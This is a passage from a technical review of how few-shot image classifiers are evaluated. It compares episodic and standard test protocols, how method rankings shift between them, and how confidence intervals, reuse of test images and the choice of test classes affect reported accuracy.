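Unlabelled queries can still help when class proportions vary. Veilleux and colleagues replaced TIM's entropy term with one that allows unequal proportions, and the new version scored 82.5% with random proportions, still ahead of SimpleShot. The only way to find how much of a transductive score depends on equal class counts is to change those counts.

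Balanced queries remain common. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) uses 15 queries per class, but its method doesn't adapt to the queries, so it can't benefit from the balance. Liu and colleagues use ten per class in both their benchmark and their training episodes.

The mix of classes in a batch also affects methods built on CLIP, which can classify unlabelled images using only the names of the classes. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 11 datasets. Plain CLIP, which takes one image at a time, averaged 65.2% accuracy. TransCLIP, a transductive method, raised this to 70.3% when every class was present, but fell to 38.9% on batches of 64 images from one to four classes. Another method, Dirichlet, scored 68.5% on the small batches but 29.5% when every class was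 present.

*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) had already reported that each of these methods does well mainly on the class mix it was designed for. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) also reported that most of them scored below plain CLIP when the classes were very unbalanced. Newer methods do much better. The one Mohammad and colleagues propose scored 82.4% on the small batches and 73.3% with all classes present.

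### Are uniform episodes a neutral average?

One argument for uniform sampling is that its average includes both easy and hard episodes. Nobody knows which classes a future user will need, so weighting every set of classes equally avoids favouring any user. Semantic sampling requires choosing a distance and how strongly to prefer similar classes, and a different choice would give a different score. In the *tiered*ImageNet experiment, semantic sampling also made little difference to which methods performed best.

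This is a reasonable defence of using uniform episodes to compare methods under fixed conditions, but a weaker one of using the score to estimate performance on new classes. Choosing uniform sampling is also a choice about which tasks matter, because it gives every set of five classes equal weight. Nearly all the weight then goes to sets of unrelated classes, like the one with the bathtub and the pizza, because there are so many more of them. People rarely need a classifier for such a set.

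Difficulty also depends on which classes are in the pool, even when episodes are sampled uniformly from it. Vinyals and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 58.8% on episodes drawn at random from 118 dog breeds, and 93.2% on episodes drawn at random from 118 mixed classes.

An average can also hide differences between methods. In *Expert Training*, a modified version of Meta-SGD gained 0.9 points on random episodes, 2.8 on easy ones and 4.4 on hard ones, but the margins of error are wide enough that this pattern could be chance. *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) found that on *mini*-ImageNet a larger network beat a four-layer one on average but not on the hardest episodes, and recommends reporting accuracy on easy and hard episodes alongside the mean. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) similarly tests models that learn classes in successive groups on an easy, a hard and a random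 class order, using the similarity between class names to build the easy and hard orders.

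## Do the two protocols rank methods in the same order?

*Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* provides the most direct evidence. Dumoulin and colleagues tested the same methods under both protocols. The best and worst methods were the same in both, but several in between changed places. Most other studies of this question compare ways of training a model using only episodic tests, so they can't show whether a different test would have changed the order.

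Dumoulin and colleagues ran the episodes on a version of Meta-Dataset with eight image datasets, and the other test on 18 tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). In each VTAB task, a method gets 1,000 labelled images covering all of the task's classes and is scored once on the complete test set. This is closer to the hybrid design described earlier than to a full standard test. One task has 397 kinds of scene, so there are only two or three labelled images for each. Methods may also adapt the whole network instead of only the final layer.

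These are the results for methods that trained only on ImageNet:

| Method | Training | Episodes | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, large network | ordinary | 75.1% (1st) | 68.0% (1st) |
| CrossTransformers | episodic | 71.6% (2nd) | 50.5% (4th) |
| BiT, small network | ordinary | 68.0% (3rd) | 62.9% (2nd) |
| MD-Transfer | ordinary | 63.2% (4th) | 56.1% (3rd) |
| ProtoMAML | episodic | 57.1% (5th) | 46.3% (5th) |
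| Prototypical networks | episodic | 53.8% (6th) | 42.0% (6th) |

BiT ("Big Transfer") and MD-Transfer train an ordinary classifier and fine-tune all of it on each new task. CrossTransformers compares parts of the query image with matching parts of the support images. ProtoMAML builds a final layer from the class centroids and then takes a few training steps.

Thirteen of the 15 pairs of methods have the same order in both columns, and both exceptions involve CrossTransformers. In a second comparison, with five methods and more training data, three of the ten pairs changed order. One method, SUR, ranked second on episodes, at 71.0%, but fourth on VTAB, at 42.9%.

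The gap between two methods can change more between protocols than their order does. With larger input images, the small BiT network scores about the same as CrossTransformers on episodes (71.5% and 71.6%) but beats it by 14 points on VTAB.

### What else differs between the two benchmarks

The two benchmarks differ in more than their protocols. Eight of the VTAB tasks involve properties such as the number of objects in a scene or the position of a shape, which is very different from identifying a bird. CrossTransformers scores 23% on the shape-position task, compared with 93% for the small BiT network. On the six VTAB tasks that use natural images, only one pair of methods is in a different order from the episodic ranking. Most of the disagreement in the table therefore seems to come from the content of the tasks, and it might also have appeared in episodes made from the same tasks.

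The methods also adapt for very different numbers of training steps. BiT takes 500 on an episode and either 2,500 or 10,000 on a VTAB task, while ProtoMAML takes ten on both. ProtoMAML improved on both benchmarks when Dumoulin and colleagues gave it 100 steps and a different learning rate.

SUR doesn't use episodic training, so that can't explain its fall. It trains a separate ordinary classifier on each of Meta-Dataset's training sources, then decides for each task how much weight to give each classifier's features. In episodic tests, it scores 92.8% on new Omniglot characters and 81.7% on new kinds of sketch, because it has a feature extractor trained on similar images for each. It scores only 50.0% on traffic signs, for which it has no such extractor. VTAB has more tasks like the traffic signs, and SUR does badly on them.

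The comparison shows that a change that improves a method's score on one benchmark may not improve it on the other. Training ProtoMAML on all the Meta-Dataset sources instead of ImageNet alone raised its episodic score by 7 points but lowered its VTAB score by 1. A larger version of SUR gained about 5 points on VTAB and less than 1 on episodes.

### Changing only the size of the task

To find out what the protocol itself does, an experimenter has to keep the model and the images the same. Chen and colleagues came close by testing five methods on *mini*-ImageNet with both 5-way and 20-way episodes. The 20-way episodes include every novel class, so they have the same list of answers as a standard test, although with only five labelled images per class:

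| Method | 4-layer network, 5-way | 4-layer network, 20-way | ResNet-18, 5-way | ResNet-18, 20-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5% | 32.3% | 74.3% | 42.0% |
| Baseline++ | 66.4% | 38.0% | 75.7% | 50.9% |
| Matching Networks | 63.5% | 34.0% | 68.9% | 36.8% |
| Prototypical networks | 64.2% | 34.6% | 73.7% | 45.0% |
| Relation Network | 66.6% | 33.7% | 69.8% | 39.2% |

With the four-layer network, the Relation Network drops from first place to fourth when the test goes from five classes to twenty. With the larger network, the order hardly changes, but the gaps between methods do. Baseline++, the ordinary classifier with a cosine final layer, leads the plain baseline by 1.4 points with five classes and by almost 9 with twenty. A researcher who ran only the 5-way test might reasonably call the two equal.

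Chen and colleagues suggest that the episodic methods did poorly in the 20-way test because they had trained on 5-way episodes. That can't fully explain the result. Prototypical networks were also trained on 5-way episodes, yet with ResNet-18 they went from just behind the plain baseline in the 5-way test to 3 points ahead of it in the 20-way test.

The number of labelled examples per class, k, can also reverse a ranking. Luo and colleagues compared two large networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other with DINO, which learns without labels. They fitted a linear layer to each support set in 5-way episodes. The network trained on labels led by 2.3 points with one example per class, but DINO led by 0.9 points with five. Sariyildiz and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with 1,000 classes, so using more classes didn't remove the effect of k, although DINO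 needed more labels to get ahead.

### Changing how the model adapts

Changing the protocol often changes the adaptation method too, such as from nearest centroid to a trained layer. Luo and colleagues tested whether the adaptation method affects how models rank, using 25 trained models on 5-way 5-shot episodes from Meta-Dataset. The models stayed in essentially the same order under all the adaptation methods. A model whose features beat another's with the nearest-centroid rule usually also did better with a linear layer or full fine-tuning.

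Their criterion is lenient, since it still counts the order as the same when two models with overlapping margins of error swap places. The models also range from a four-layer network trained on 64 classes to CLIP, and models that different are easy to rank consistently. Even so, there is an exception, a prototypical network trained on ImageNet that scores below a method named S2M2 under seven adaptation methods but 1.5 points above it when the tester fine-tunes the whole network.

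Tests without episodes can also rank models differently from one another. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) compared 26 models of electrical brain recordings on 23 tasks, using both a linear probe and full fine-tuning. Of the 325 pairs of models, 80 (24.6%) changed order between the two average scores. On individual tasks, the figure was 37.4%. By comparison, 13% of pairs changed order in Dumoulin and colleagues' first comparison and 30% in the second. Those two percentages come from very few methods, but they give no reason to think that rankings from episodes differ unusually often from those of other tests.

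*Improving Representational Continuity via Continued Pretraining* (2023) found something similar for methods that learn one task after another. The best two methods under a nearest-neighbour or linear test were not the best two when evaluated by fitting a linear layer and then fine-tuning the network.

The ranking of adaptation methods also depends on the task. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with an ordinary ResNet-12, full fine-tuning beat the nearest-centroid rule by 0.9 points on *mini*-ImageNet and by 7.9 on Meta-Dataset. Both tests were 5-way 5-shot, so the amount of labelled data can't explain the difference. Meta-Dataset's images are much less like the training data, and changing the extractor helps more there. In other tests, which varied N and k, a linear layer did relatively well as the number of examples increased, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the number of classes increased.

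This helps explain why researchers on different benchmarks came to prefer different methods. Episodes on *mini*-ImageNet usually have 5 or 25 labelled images of fairly familiar kinds of object, while those on Meta-Dataset average several hundred for most of its sources. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting several values of N and k on datasets at different distances from the training data. (How the tester fine-tunes matters as well. In *Plex* (2022), a linear layer beat full fine-tuning on ImageNet with one label per class and lost by 2 to 3 points with five or more. Luo and colleagues got fine-tuning to lead even with one example, at least on Meta-Dataset, and stress the need for separate learning rates for the extractor and the final layer.)

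### The same episodes with less familiar classes

A fixed protocol doesn't guarantee a fixed order either. Chen and colleagues scored six methods on 5-way 5-shot episodes, all with ResNet-18, and changed only where the base and novel classes came from:

| Method | Birds → new birds | *mini*-ImageNet → its novel classes | *mini*-ImageNet → birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.9% (6th) | 74.3% (2nd) | 65.6% (1st) |
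| Baseline++ | 83.6% (4th) | 75.7% (1st) | 62.0% (2nd) |
| Prototypical networks | 86.6% (1st) | 73.7% (3rd) | 62.0% (3rd) |
| Relation Network | 84.1% (3rd) | 69.8% (4th) | 57.7% (4th) |
| Matching Networks | 84.5% (2nd) | 68.9% (5th) | 53.1% (5th) |
| MAML | 83.5% (5th) | 65.7% (6th) | 51.3% (6th) |

The plain baseline moves from last to first as the novel classes become less similar to the training classes. MAML, which makes only a few small updates in each episode, scores 14 points lower than the baseline on the unfamiliar bird classes.

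In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues let MAML take 100 updates and gave Matching Networks a trained final layer. Both improved significantly, especially on the unfamiliar birds, which suggests that much of their deficit came from adapting too little at test time rather than from episodic training producing worse features. The same treatment sometimes made prototypical networks worse when the new classes were similar to the old ones.

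In this study, a deeper network changed the order of the methods on *mini*-ImageNet, where the baseline rose from last place to third. The gap between the best and worst 5-shot scores there also grew, from 4 points with a four-layer network to 10 with a 34-layer one. People often cite the study for the finding that deeper networks shrink the differences between methods, which is true for birds, where the gap fell from 15 points to 5.

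Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, went in the other direction and tested episodic methods on tasks of the kind they had trained on. One set of tasks uses photographs of shoes. Each task asks which shoes have a certain pair of attributes, such as a high heel and a pointed toe, and the experimenters draw the training and test tasks at random from the same pool. The table compares 5-shot results on those tasks, after training on 50 of them, with results on *mini*-ImageNet's novel classes:

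| Method | Shoe tasks, same pool | *mini*-ImageNet, novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 77.7% (1st) | 76.2% (3rd) |
| MetaOptNet with ridge regression | 74.8% (2nd) | 77.2% (2nd) |
| MetaOptNet with a support-vector machine | 74.1% (3rd) | 77.7% (1st) |
| MAML (simplified version) | 69.9% (4th) | 76.0% (4th) |

(MetaOptNet also trains in episodes, but it fits a small linear classifier to each support set instead of taking averages.)

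Shoes and *mini*-ImageNet differ in many ways, so Setlur and colleagues looked for the same reversal within single datasets. On four datasets, they scored each trained model on both base-class and novel-class tasks, with the same N and k. For *mini*-ImageNet, they built the base-class tasks from about 700 unused photographs of each class. Where a dataset had no spare photographs, they held some back from training. Prototypical networks always ranked first among the four episodic methods on base-class tasks, but the order often changed on the novel classes. Two methods that start with ordinary training beat all four on the novel classes but couldn't beat the best of them on the base classes.

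They also built mixed episodes, in which each class was novel with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise came from the base classes. On *mini*-ImageNet, the ranking of methods on base classes mostly held up to a $\lambda$ of about 0.2. For most pairs of methods, the order reversed at most once as $\lambda$ rose, but the $\lambda$ at which it reversed varied between datasets. A researcher who doesn't know how different future classes will be can't tell whether their case falls before or after the reversal.

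When Setlur and colleagues held out some of the shoe attributes and tested on those, prototypical networks again came first in the 5-shot test, with 74.7% to the support-vector version's 72.8%. The earlier results therefore don't show that prototypical networks are generally weak on new classes.

### Choosing which version of a model to rank

Researchers usually judge a method by the saved snapshot that scores highest on the validation classes. Setlur and colleagues checked whether such snapshots also do well on the novel classes. They ranked snapshots from every stage of training by their scores on each set of classes.

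The rankings were only weakly correlated on two benchmarks made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In one run on *mini*-ImageNet, a prototypical network's accuracy on the validation classes mostly held or rose throughout training, while its accuracy on the novel classes began to fall after the 30th stage. From then on, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.12). Validation was consistently more reliable when the validation and test tasks came from the same pool, which suggests that the change of classes causes the problem.

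On one of the CIFAR-100 benchmarks, picking a snapshot in the usual way cost between 0.7 and 1.2 points of accuracy on the novel classes, compared with the best snapshot available. The methods' best possible scores often differed by less than 1.5 points. Snapshot choice alone could therefore put two methods in the wrong order. (So can the choice of the 20 novel classes.)

Using fresh photographs of the base classes isn't a dependable fix:

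| Snapshot chosen by | Prototypical network, *tiered*ImageNet | MetaOptNet with a support-vector machine, CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Best on base classes | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Best on validation classes | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Best on novel classes (not allowed in practice) | 80.5% | 82.8% |

Using base classes to choose the snapshot gave the better result in the first case but lowered the score by more than 2 points in the second. The same problem would arise in a standard held-out-class test if the experimenter used other classes to choose the snapshot.

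### Does training in episodes help?

Whether to train in episodes is a separate dispute, and nearly all the evidence on it comes from episodic tests. Supporters of episodic training cite Vinyals and colleagues' principle that training should match the test. They also argue that someone with five labelled photographs wants a classifier immediately, so training should reward features that work with little or no further learning.

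Setlur and colleagues' base-class results give the first argument some support, since the best episodic method beat the ordinary ones. But the training and test tasks there shared classes as well as format. On novel classes, where only the format matched, the methods that start with ordinary training did better. Setlur and colleagues also found that training prototypical networks on episodes with more classes than the test episodes, as Snell and colleagues recommended, helped on novel classes but hurt on base classes, so matching the format exactly was best only when the classes matched too.

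In 1-shot tests on handwritten characters, however, Chen and colleagues found that all four episodic methods beat both baselines. The episodic methods still did better when the models were trained on Omniglot and tested on EMNIST, a separate collection of letters and digits. They scored between 70% and 76%, while the baselines scored 64% and 65%. With five examples per class, the difference almost vanished. Chen and colleagues attribute the baselines' poor 1-shot scores to overfitting, because the baselines were trained without the usual random changes to the images.

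Laenen and Bertinetto (2021), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, asked what happens if a method stops training in episodes and otherwise changes as little as possible. In an episode, Matching Networks and prototypical networks learn only from comparisons between the support set and the query set. Take a training episode with 20 classes, 5 support images and 15 queries per class. The number of pairs that contribute is

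$$(20 \times 5) \times (20 \times 15) = 30{,}000$$

But the episode contains 400 images, which form

$$\binom{400}{2} = 79{,}800$$

pairs. The other 62% go unused, although every image has a label and any pair could teach the network something.

Their alternative uses all the pairs. It draws ordinary batches of images and trains the network so that images of the same class end up close together. This is an older technique, Neighbourhood Component Analysis (NCA). For the test, they kept standard 5-way episodes and the nearest-centroid rule:

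| Training | *mini*-ImageNet, 1-shot | *mini*-ImageNet, 5-shot | *tiered*ImageNet, 1-shot | *tiered*ImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks, original episode sizes | 59.8% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 81.3% |
| Prototypical networks, best episode sizes found | 61.3% | 77.8% | 66.9% | 82.2% |
| NCA, no episodes | 62.6% | 78.3% | 68.4% | 83.2% |

To check that the lost pairs were the cause, Laenen and Bertinetto also trained NCA with some of its pairs removed at random. Its accuracy fell to about that of episodic models that used the same number of pairs. Removing the split between support and query sets raised the episodic models' accuracy, while removing only the centroids lowered it slightly.

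This is good evidence that episodes waste data for this family of methods. The improvement is modest, though, and on *mini*-ImageNet's 5-shot test most of it came from choosing better episode sizes, which doesn't require giving up episodes. Even for the 1-shot test, the best sizes used five support examples per class, so they didn't match the test. The argument about pairs doesn't apply directly to MAML, which learns each task by updating weights.

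Luo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on random subsets of ImageNet's classes, both as an ordinary classifier and as a prototypical network, to see how each style of training responds to more data. Both processed the same number of images. Few-shot error fell steadily in both cases as they added classes. The two did about equally well with little data, but the ordinary classifier did better than the prototypical network as the data grew. Luo and colleagues suspect this is because an ordinary classifier has to separate all the classes at once, including the very similar ones, while an episode usually contains only a few. They didn't test that explanation, and because prototypical networks are so sensitive to episode size, better episodes might have closed part of the gap.

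Some methods, such as Meta-Baseline, start with ordinary training and finish with episodes. In Luo and colleagues' tests with ResNet-12 and the nearest-centroid rule, Meta-Baseline beat ordinary training alone by 2 points on *mini*-ImageNet's 1-shot episodes. On the 5-shot episodes, and on Meta-Dataset with either number of shots, the difference was within the margin of error. Finishing with episodes may therefore help when labels are very scarce and the new classes resemble the training classes.

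With ordinary training, a better classifier of the base classes is not necessarily better on new ones. Luo and colleagues compared the ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 36 networks trained on ImageNet labels with their average few-shot accuracy on other datasets. ConvNeXt-B scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the few-shot tasks, while DenseNet-161, an older network, scored 76.4% and 81.4%. Among networks trained without labels, however, the two scores rose together.

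Methods differ in how fast they adapt. Luo and colleagues report that the nearest-centroid rule usually finishes a task within a second, while fine-tuning the whole network takes from several minutes to several hours. Accuracy tables leave out this difference, which could easily decide which method someone uses. But the speed comes from the adaptation rule, which an ordinary classifier can also use. With ResNet-50, ImageNet training and the nearest-centroid rule, an ordinary classifier scored 79.0% on 5-way 5-shot episodes from Meta-Dataset, compared with 68.4% for a prototypical network.

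## How much does an average over episodes tell us?

Papers on few-shot learning usually report an average with a margin, such as 68.96 ± 0.89. The margin comes from the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval:

$$\bar{a} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{E}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average accuracy over $E$ episodes, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the episode accuracies, measures how far single episodes typically fall from that average. If a tester repeated the run many times with new random episodes, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the average accuracy over all possible episodes.

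The example above comes from *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* (Fu, Cao and Wu, 2022), which reports results from 500 5-way 1-shot episodes on *mini*-ImageNet with a method named LR-DC. The worst episode scored 37.33% and the best close to 100%, yet the margin is less than a point because it describes the average, not a single episode. The margin implies a $\sigma$ of about 10 points.

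Since $E$ is in the denominator, running more episodes shrinks the margin. Fu and colleagues list two other methods, S2M2 at 64.93 ± 0.18 and MixtFSL at 64.31 ± 0.79. Their standard deviations are similar, at 9.2 and 9.9 points. The margins differ mainly because, according to the formula, the first result averages about 10,000 episodes and the second about 600.

### Images that appear in several episodes

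A typical run of 600 5-way 5-shot episodes on *mini*-ImageNet uses each of the 12,000 test images about five times, counting support images as well as queries. If those images are easier than other photographs of the same classes, the average accuracy will be too high, and the margin of error won't reflect it. Running a million episodes on the same images would bring the margin close to zero without correcting this bias.

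Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, therefore distinguish two kinds of interval. A closed interval gives the likely range of results if someone repeats the test on exactly the same data. An open interval is meant to give the range for new data from the same source. To estimate the second, they drew episodes without using any image twice, and stopped when fewer than five classes had enough images left. These are their 5-way 5-shot results for CLIP's features with logistic regression, which is a trained linear layer:

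| Dataset | Test images | 600 episodes, images reused | No image reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

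Across all the paper's datasets, extractors and methods, the margin without reuse is on average about four times as wide as with reuse. One sentence in the paper reverses this ratio, but the table is clear. Each episode needs 100 images, so DTD has enough for at most eight episodes without reuse. On Quickdraw, the margin is narrower without reuse because the dataset has enough images for more than 600 episodes.

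Reusing images lets the tester try each image in many combinations, which makes the average more stable than one from eight separate episodes. But it is a mistake to calculate the margin as if every episode used new images. For the reused DTD score, a fair margin to allow for the choice of images is probably between ±0.52 and ±4.50.

On Traffic Signs, the average itself drops by six points, far more than either margin, probably because the classes have very different numbers of images. Once the small classes run out of images, later episodes can draw only on the large ones, so the two columns measure accuracy on different mixes of classes.

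Classes also still repeat across episodes. Lafargue and colleagues treat both classes and images as fresh draws from a wider population, but their procedure removes only the used images, so a class can reappear as long as it has 20 images left. DTD has seven test classes, so any two five-way episodes share at least three. Even ±4.50 is therefore not a margin of error for accuracy on new kinds of texture.

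### Paired tests

It takes less data to find out which of two methods is better than to measure either one precisely, because an episode that is hard for one method is often hard for the other. In a paired test, both methods run on the same episodes. The tester subtracts one accuracy from the other in each episode and calculates an interval for the average difference. The variance of the difference is

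$$\operatorname{Var}(a_e - b_e) = \operatorname{Var}(a_e) + \operatorname{Var}(b_e) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(a_e, b_e)$$

where $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the two accuracies in episode $e$. The last term is large when the two methods find the same episodes hard.

For one pair of methods on Traffic Signs, Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675. Suppose that two methods with this correlation each have a margin of ±1 point. The gap needed to call one of them better depends on the test:

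| Test | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The two intervals must not overlap | 2.0 points |
| Interval for the difference, separate episodes | 1.4 points |
| Interval for the difference, same episodes | 0.8 points |

Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between combinations of extractor and adaptation method, without reusing images. They reached a conclusion in 57 comparisons by checking whether the confidence intervals overlapped, and in 94 by using paired tests. Some of the increase comes from dropping the overlap rule, which is stricter than necessary even when the combinations are tested on separate episodes.

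The usual procedure, which reuses images and does not pair the tests, had given 114 conclusions. Paired tests without reuse failed to confirm 12 of them. The order reversed in one case, on Traffic Signs, where fine-tuned DINO beat CLIP with the nearest-centroid rule in the usual test but lost in the paired one. Lafargue and colleagues take this as a sign that a method can win on one dataset and lose on the wider population it was drawn from. A change in the mix of classes seems a more likely cause, because DINO's scores on that dataset fell by 8 to 9 points when the sampling changed, while CLIP's fell by 6 to 7.

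To make a paired comparison between a new method and an old one, researchers need the episodes and the old method's accuracy on each of them, but most papers publish only the average accuracy.

### Drawing different test classes

Setlur and colleagues measured how much a comparison between models depends on which classes are in the test. They compared a prototypical network and a MetaOptNet model with ridge regression, both trained on *mini*-ImageNet, on 120 ImageNet classes that neither had trained on. One model was better by 0.5 points. They then repeated the comparison 100 times, each time drawing 20 of the 120 classes at random to stand in for the benchmark's novel classes. Each comparison used 20,000 episodes to make the noise from sampling episodes very small.

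In 15% of the draws, the worse model scored higher. In another 25%, the better model's lead was more than twice its true size. For comparison, Setlur and colleagues repeatedly tested two ordinary classifiers, which also differed by 0.5 points, on random photographs of the classes they had trained on. The worse classifier scored higher in only 3% of those draws.

They varied the set-up in several ways:

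| Dataset | Base classes | Test classes | Drawn from | True gap | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mini*-ImageNet | 64 | 20 | 120 | 0.5 points | 15% |
| *mini*-ImageNet | 64 | 20 | 552 | 0.5 points | 20% |
| *mini*-ImageNet | 64 | 20 | 552 | 1.0 point | 10% |
| *tiered*ImageNet | 64 | 160 | 552 | 0.5 points | 0% |
| *tiered*ImageNet | 351 | 20 | 552 | 0.5 points | 9% |
| *tiered*ImageNet | 351 | 160 | 552 | 0.5 points | 0% |

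With 160 test classes, none of the 100 draws reversed the order, which is about what simple sampling theory predicts. A 20% reversal rate implies that the measured gap varies by roughly 0.6 points between sets of 20 classes. With eight times as many classes, the variation should shrink to about 0.2 points, which is small compared with a true gap of 0.5.

A single model's score varies much more across sets of classes than the gap between two models does. The prototypical network's average had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across sets of 20 classes drawn from the pool of 120, and 3.1 points on *tiered*ImageNet, which has a pool of 552. The gap varies less because both models are tested on the same classes, which is also the advantage of the paired test.

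### What more episodes can't reduce

The uncertainty in an episodic score, as an estimate of accuracy on new classes from the same source, has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{a}) = V_{\text{classes}} + V_{\text{images}} + \frac{V_{\text{episodes}}}{E}$$

The first part is how much the score would change with other test classes, the second is how much it would change with other images of the same classes, and the third is how much it depends on which episodes the tester drew. Only the third shrinks as $E$ grows, and the usual margin covers only that part.

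Suppose that episode accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, and use Setlur and colleagues' 2.5 points for the choice of 20 classes. (Each class brings its own photographs, so that figure includes some of the variation from images.) The 95% margins are then:

| Episodes | Usual margin | Margin including the choice of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | ±0.64 | ±4.9 |
| 10,000 | ±0.16 | ±4.9 |
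| 1,000,000 | ±0.02 | ±4.9 |

Averaging over a million episodes instead of 600 makes the reported score look far more precise, but we learn almost nothing more about how the model would perform on other classes.

The episode part has two sources of its own. Landolsi and Kahl (2024), in *Tiny models from tiny data*, give the formula

$$V_{\text{episodes}} = \frac{a(1-a)}{Q} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{Q}\right)\sigma_a^2$$

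where $a$ is the average accuracy, $Q$ is the total number of queries in an episode, and $\sigma_a$ is the spread that would remain if the tester could measure each episode's accuracy perfectly. The first term is the luck of the queries. For Fu and colleagues' run, with 75 queries per episode, it accounts for about 28% of the variance. Unlimited queries would narrow the margin from ±0.89 to ±0.76, and the rest comes from real differences between episodes.

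Landolsi and Kahl wanted the formula because their method generates thousands of artificial training images for each episode, which makes running 600 episodes very slow. They ran 120 instead and used all 595 remaining images of each class as queries. Their margin was ±0.50, close to the ±0.48 of an earlier method. But the formula assumes independent episodes, and this design uses each *mini*-ImageNet image about 30 times, so the margin again applies to a fixed set of images.

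Lafargue and colleagues recommend the opposite, fewer queries and more episodes, because they are short of images, not computing time. If no image can appear twice, every extra query takes an image that another episode could have used. They got the narrowest intervals with about five queries per class in 5-shot tests and one in 1-shot tests. The benefit was small, with 97 conclusive paired comparisons instead of 94.

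### The same question for a standard test

A standard held-out-class test samples no episodes, so the third part disappears and the other two remain. With 2,000 test images and an accuracy of 70%, the margin for the choice of test images alone is ±2.0 points. For one of ImageNet-CoG's groups, with 50,000 test images, it is about ±0.4 points.

The classes are also a sample. If accuracy varies between classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average is 3.4 points over 20 classes and 0.5 points over 1,000. These figures are only a rough guide, since a class's accuracy also depends on which other classes are possible answers. A standard test on *mini*-ImageNet's 20 novel classes is therefore no better a sample of the world's classes than episodes drawn from the same 20. A test like ImageNet-CoG has an advantage because of its larger number of classes.

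Papers often leave this uncertainty out. *Laplacian Regularized Few-Shot Learning* (2020), which introduced LaplacianShot, reports average accuracy over 10,000 episodes with a 95% interval for its 5-way tests. For a test with 227 classes at once, it reports average accuracy over classes and over all test images, with no interval. The interval is missing because these figures come from a single task, but a reader could easily take them to be more certain.

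With frozen features, a tester can measure some of the missing variation in seconds by refitting the final layer on different training images and seeing how much the score changes. Retraining the extractor from a different random start takes much more compute, and neither protocol's usual margin of error includes the variation this causes. Measuring how much the score depends on the choice of classes requires more classes.

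### One new task

Someone with five new classes and a few labelled photographs of each faces one episode, not an average of 600. Fu and colleagues found that episode accuracies roughly follow a bell curve. If they do, about 95% of the episodes in their run fall between 49% and 89%. Some of that spread comes from chance in which queries were drawn, but without it the range would still be about 52% to 86%.

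Fu and colleagues argue that a product that occasionally fails badly is worse than one with slightly lower average accuracy, and propose also reporting accuracy on the worst episode. Methods rank differently by that measure. S2M2 is 3.6 points behind LR-DC on average, but their worst episodes are almost identical, at 37.6% and 37.3%. However, the worst score depends on how many episodes are run, so it means little without that number. If episode accuracy followed a normal distribution with LR-DC's average and spread, the expected worst score would be about 38% in 500 episodes and about 30% in 10,000.

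Part of the spread comes from how similar the classes in an episode are, and part from the support images. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, isolated the effect of the support images by keeping the five classes and the queries fixed. They set aside 200 images of each class as queries and searched the other 400 for the worst support set. They started with random images, tried every candidate for the first class, kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy, and moved on to the next class.

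In one task the classes were snail, red pepper, bed, plain and telephone. Accuracy was 73.5% with one snail photograph and 53.8% with the worst one. After the search had also replaced the red pepper, it was 37%, and after all five it was 2.9%. Most of the chosen photographs look perfectly normal. These are the averages for prototypical networks on *mini*-ImageNet:

| Examples per class | Worst support set found | Random support sets | Best support set found |
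|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 53.4% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 75.9% | 87.3% |

The other five methods in the study also had very low worst-case accuracy with one example per class. With ten examples per class, five of the six methods still scored below the 20% chance level on the worst *mini*-ImageNet sets. On the worst CIFAR-FS sets, five of the six scored slightly above chance, between 22% and 32%.

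Users should expect these failures to be rare. The search uses the correct answers to the queries to choose the images. It tests only a few thousand of about 10 trillion combinations, but it is designed to find bad ones. None of Fu and colleagues' 500 random episodes came close to 5%.

We also can't infer much about the features from the low scores. On one task, the worst support set gave a score of 2.9%, but when Agarwal and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to all 400 candidate images per class, using the same extractor, it scored 94.3%. These features would have scored highly on a standard test.

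Training one MetaOptNet model on the worst support sets made it robust to bad examples only for classes it had seen in training. Its worst-case accuracy rose from 10% to 93% on base classes but stayed at 5% on novel classes.

### Estimating accuracy from the support set alone

A user can't check a new classifier against 75 labelled queries, because anyone with 75 more labels would use them for training. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) tests whether the support set can be used for both training and checking. For example, 5-fold cross-validation divides the 25 labelled images of a 5-way 5-shot task into five groups. It trains a classifier on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every image has been classified once.

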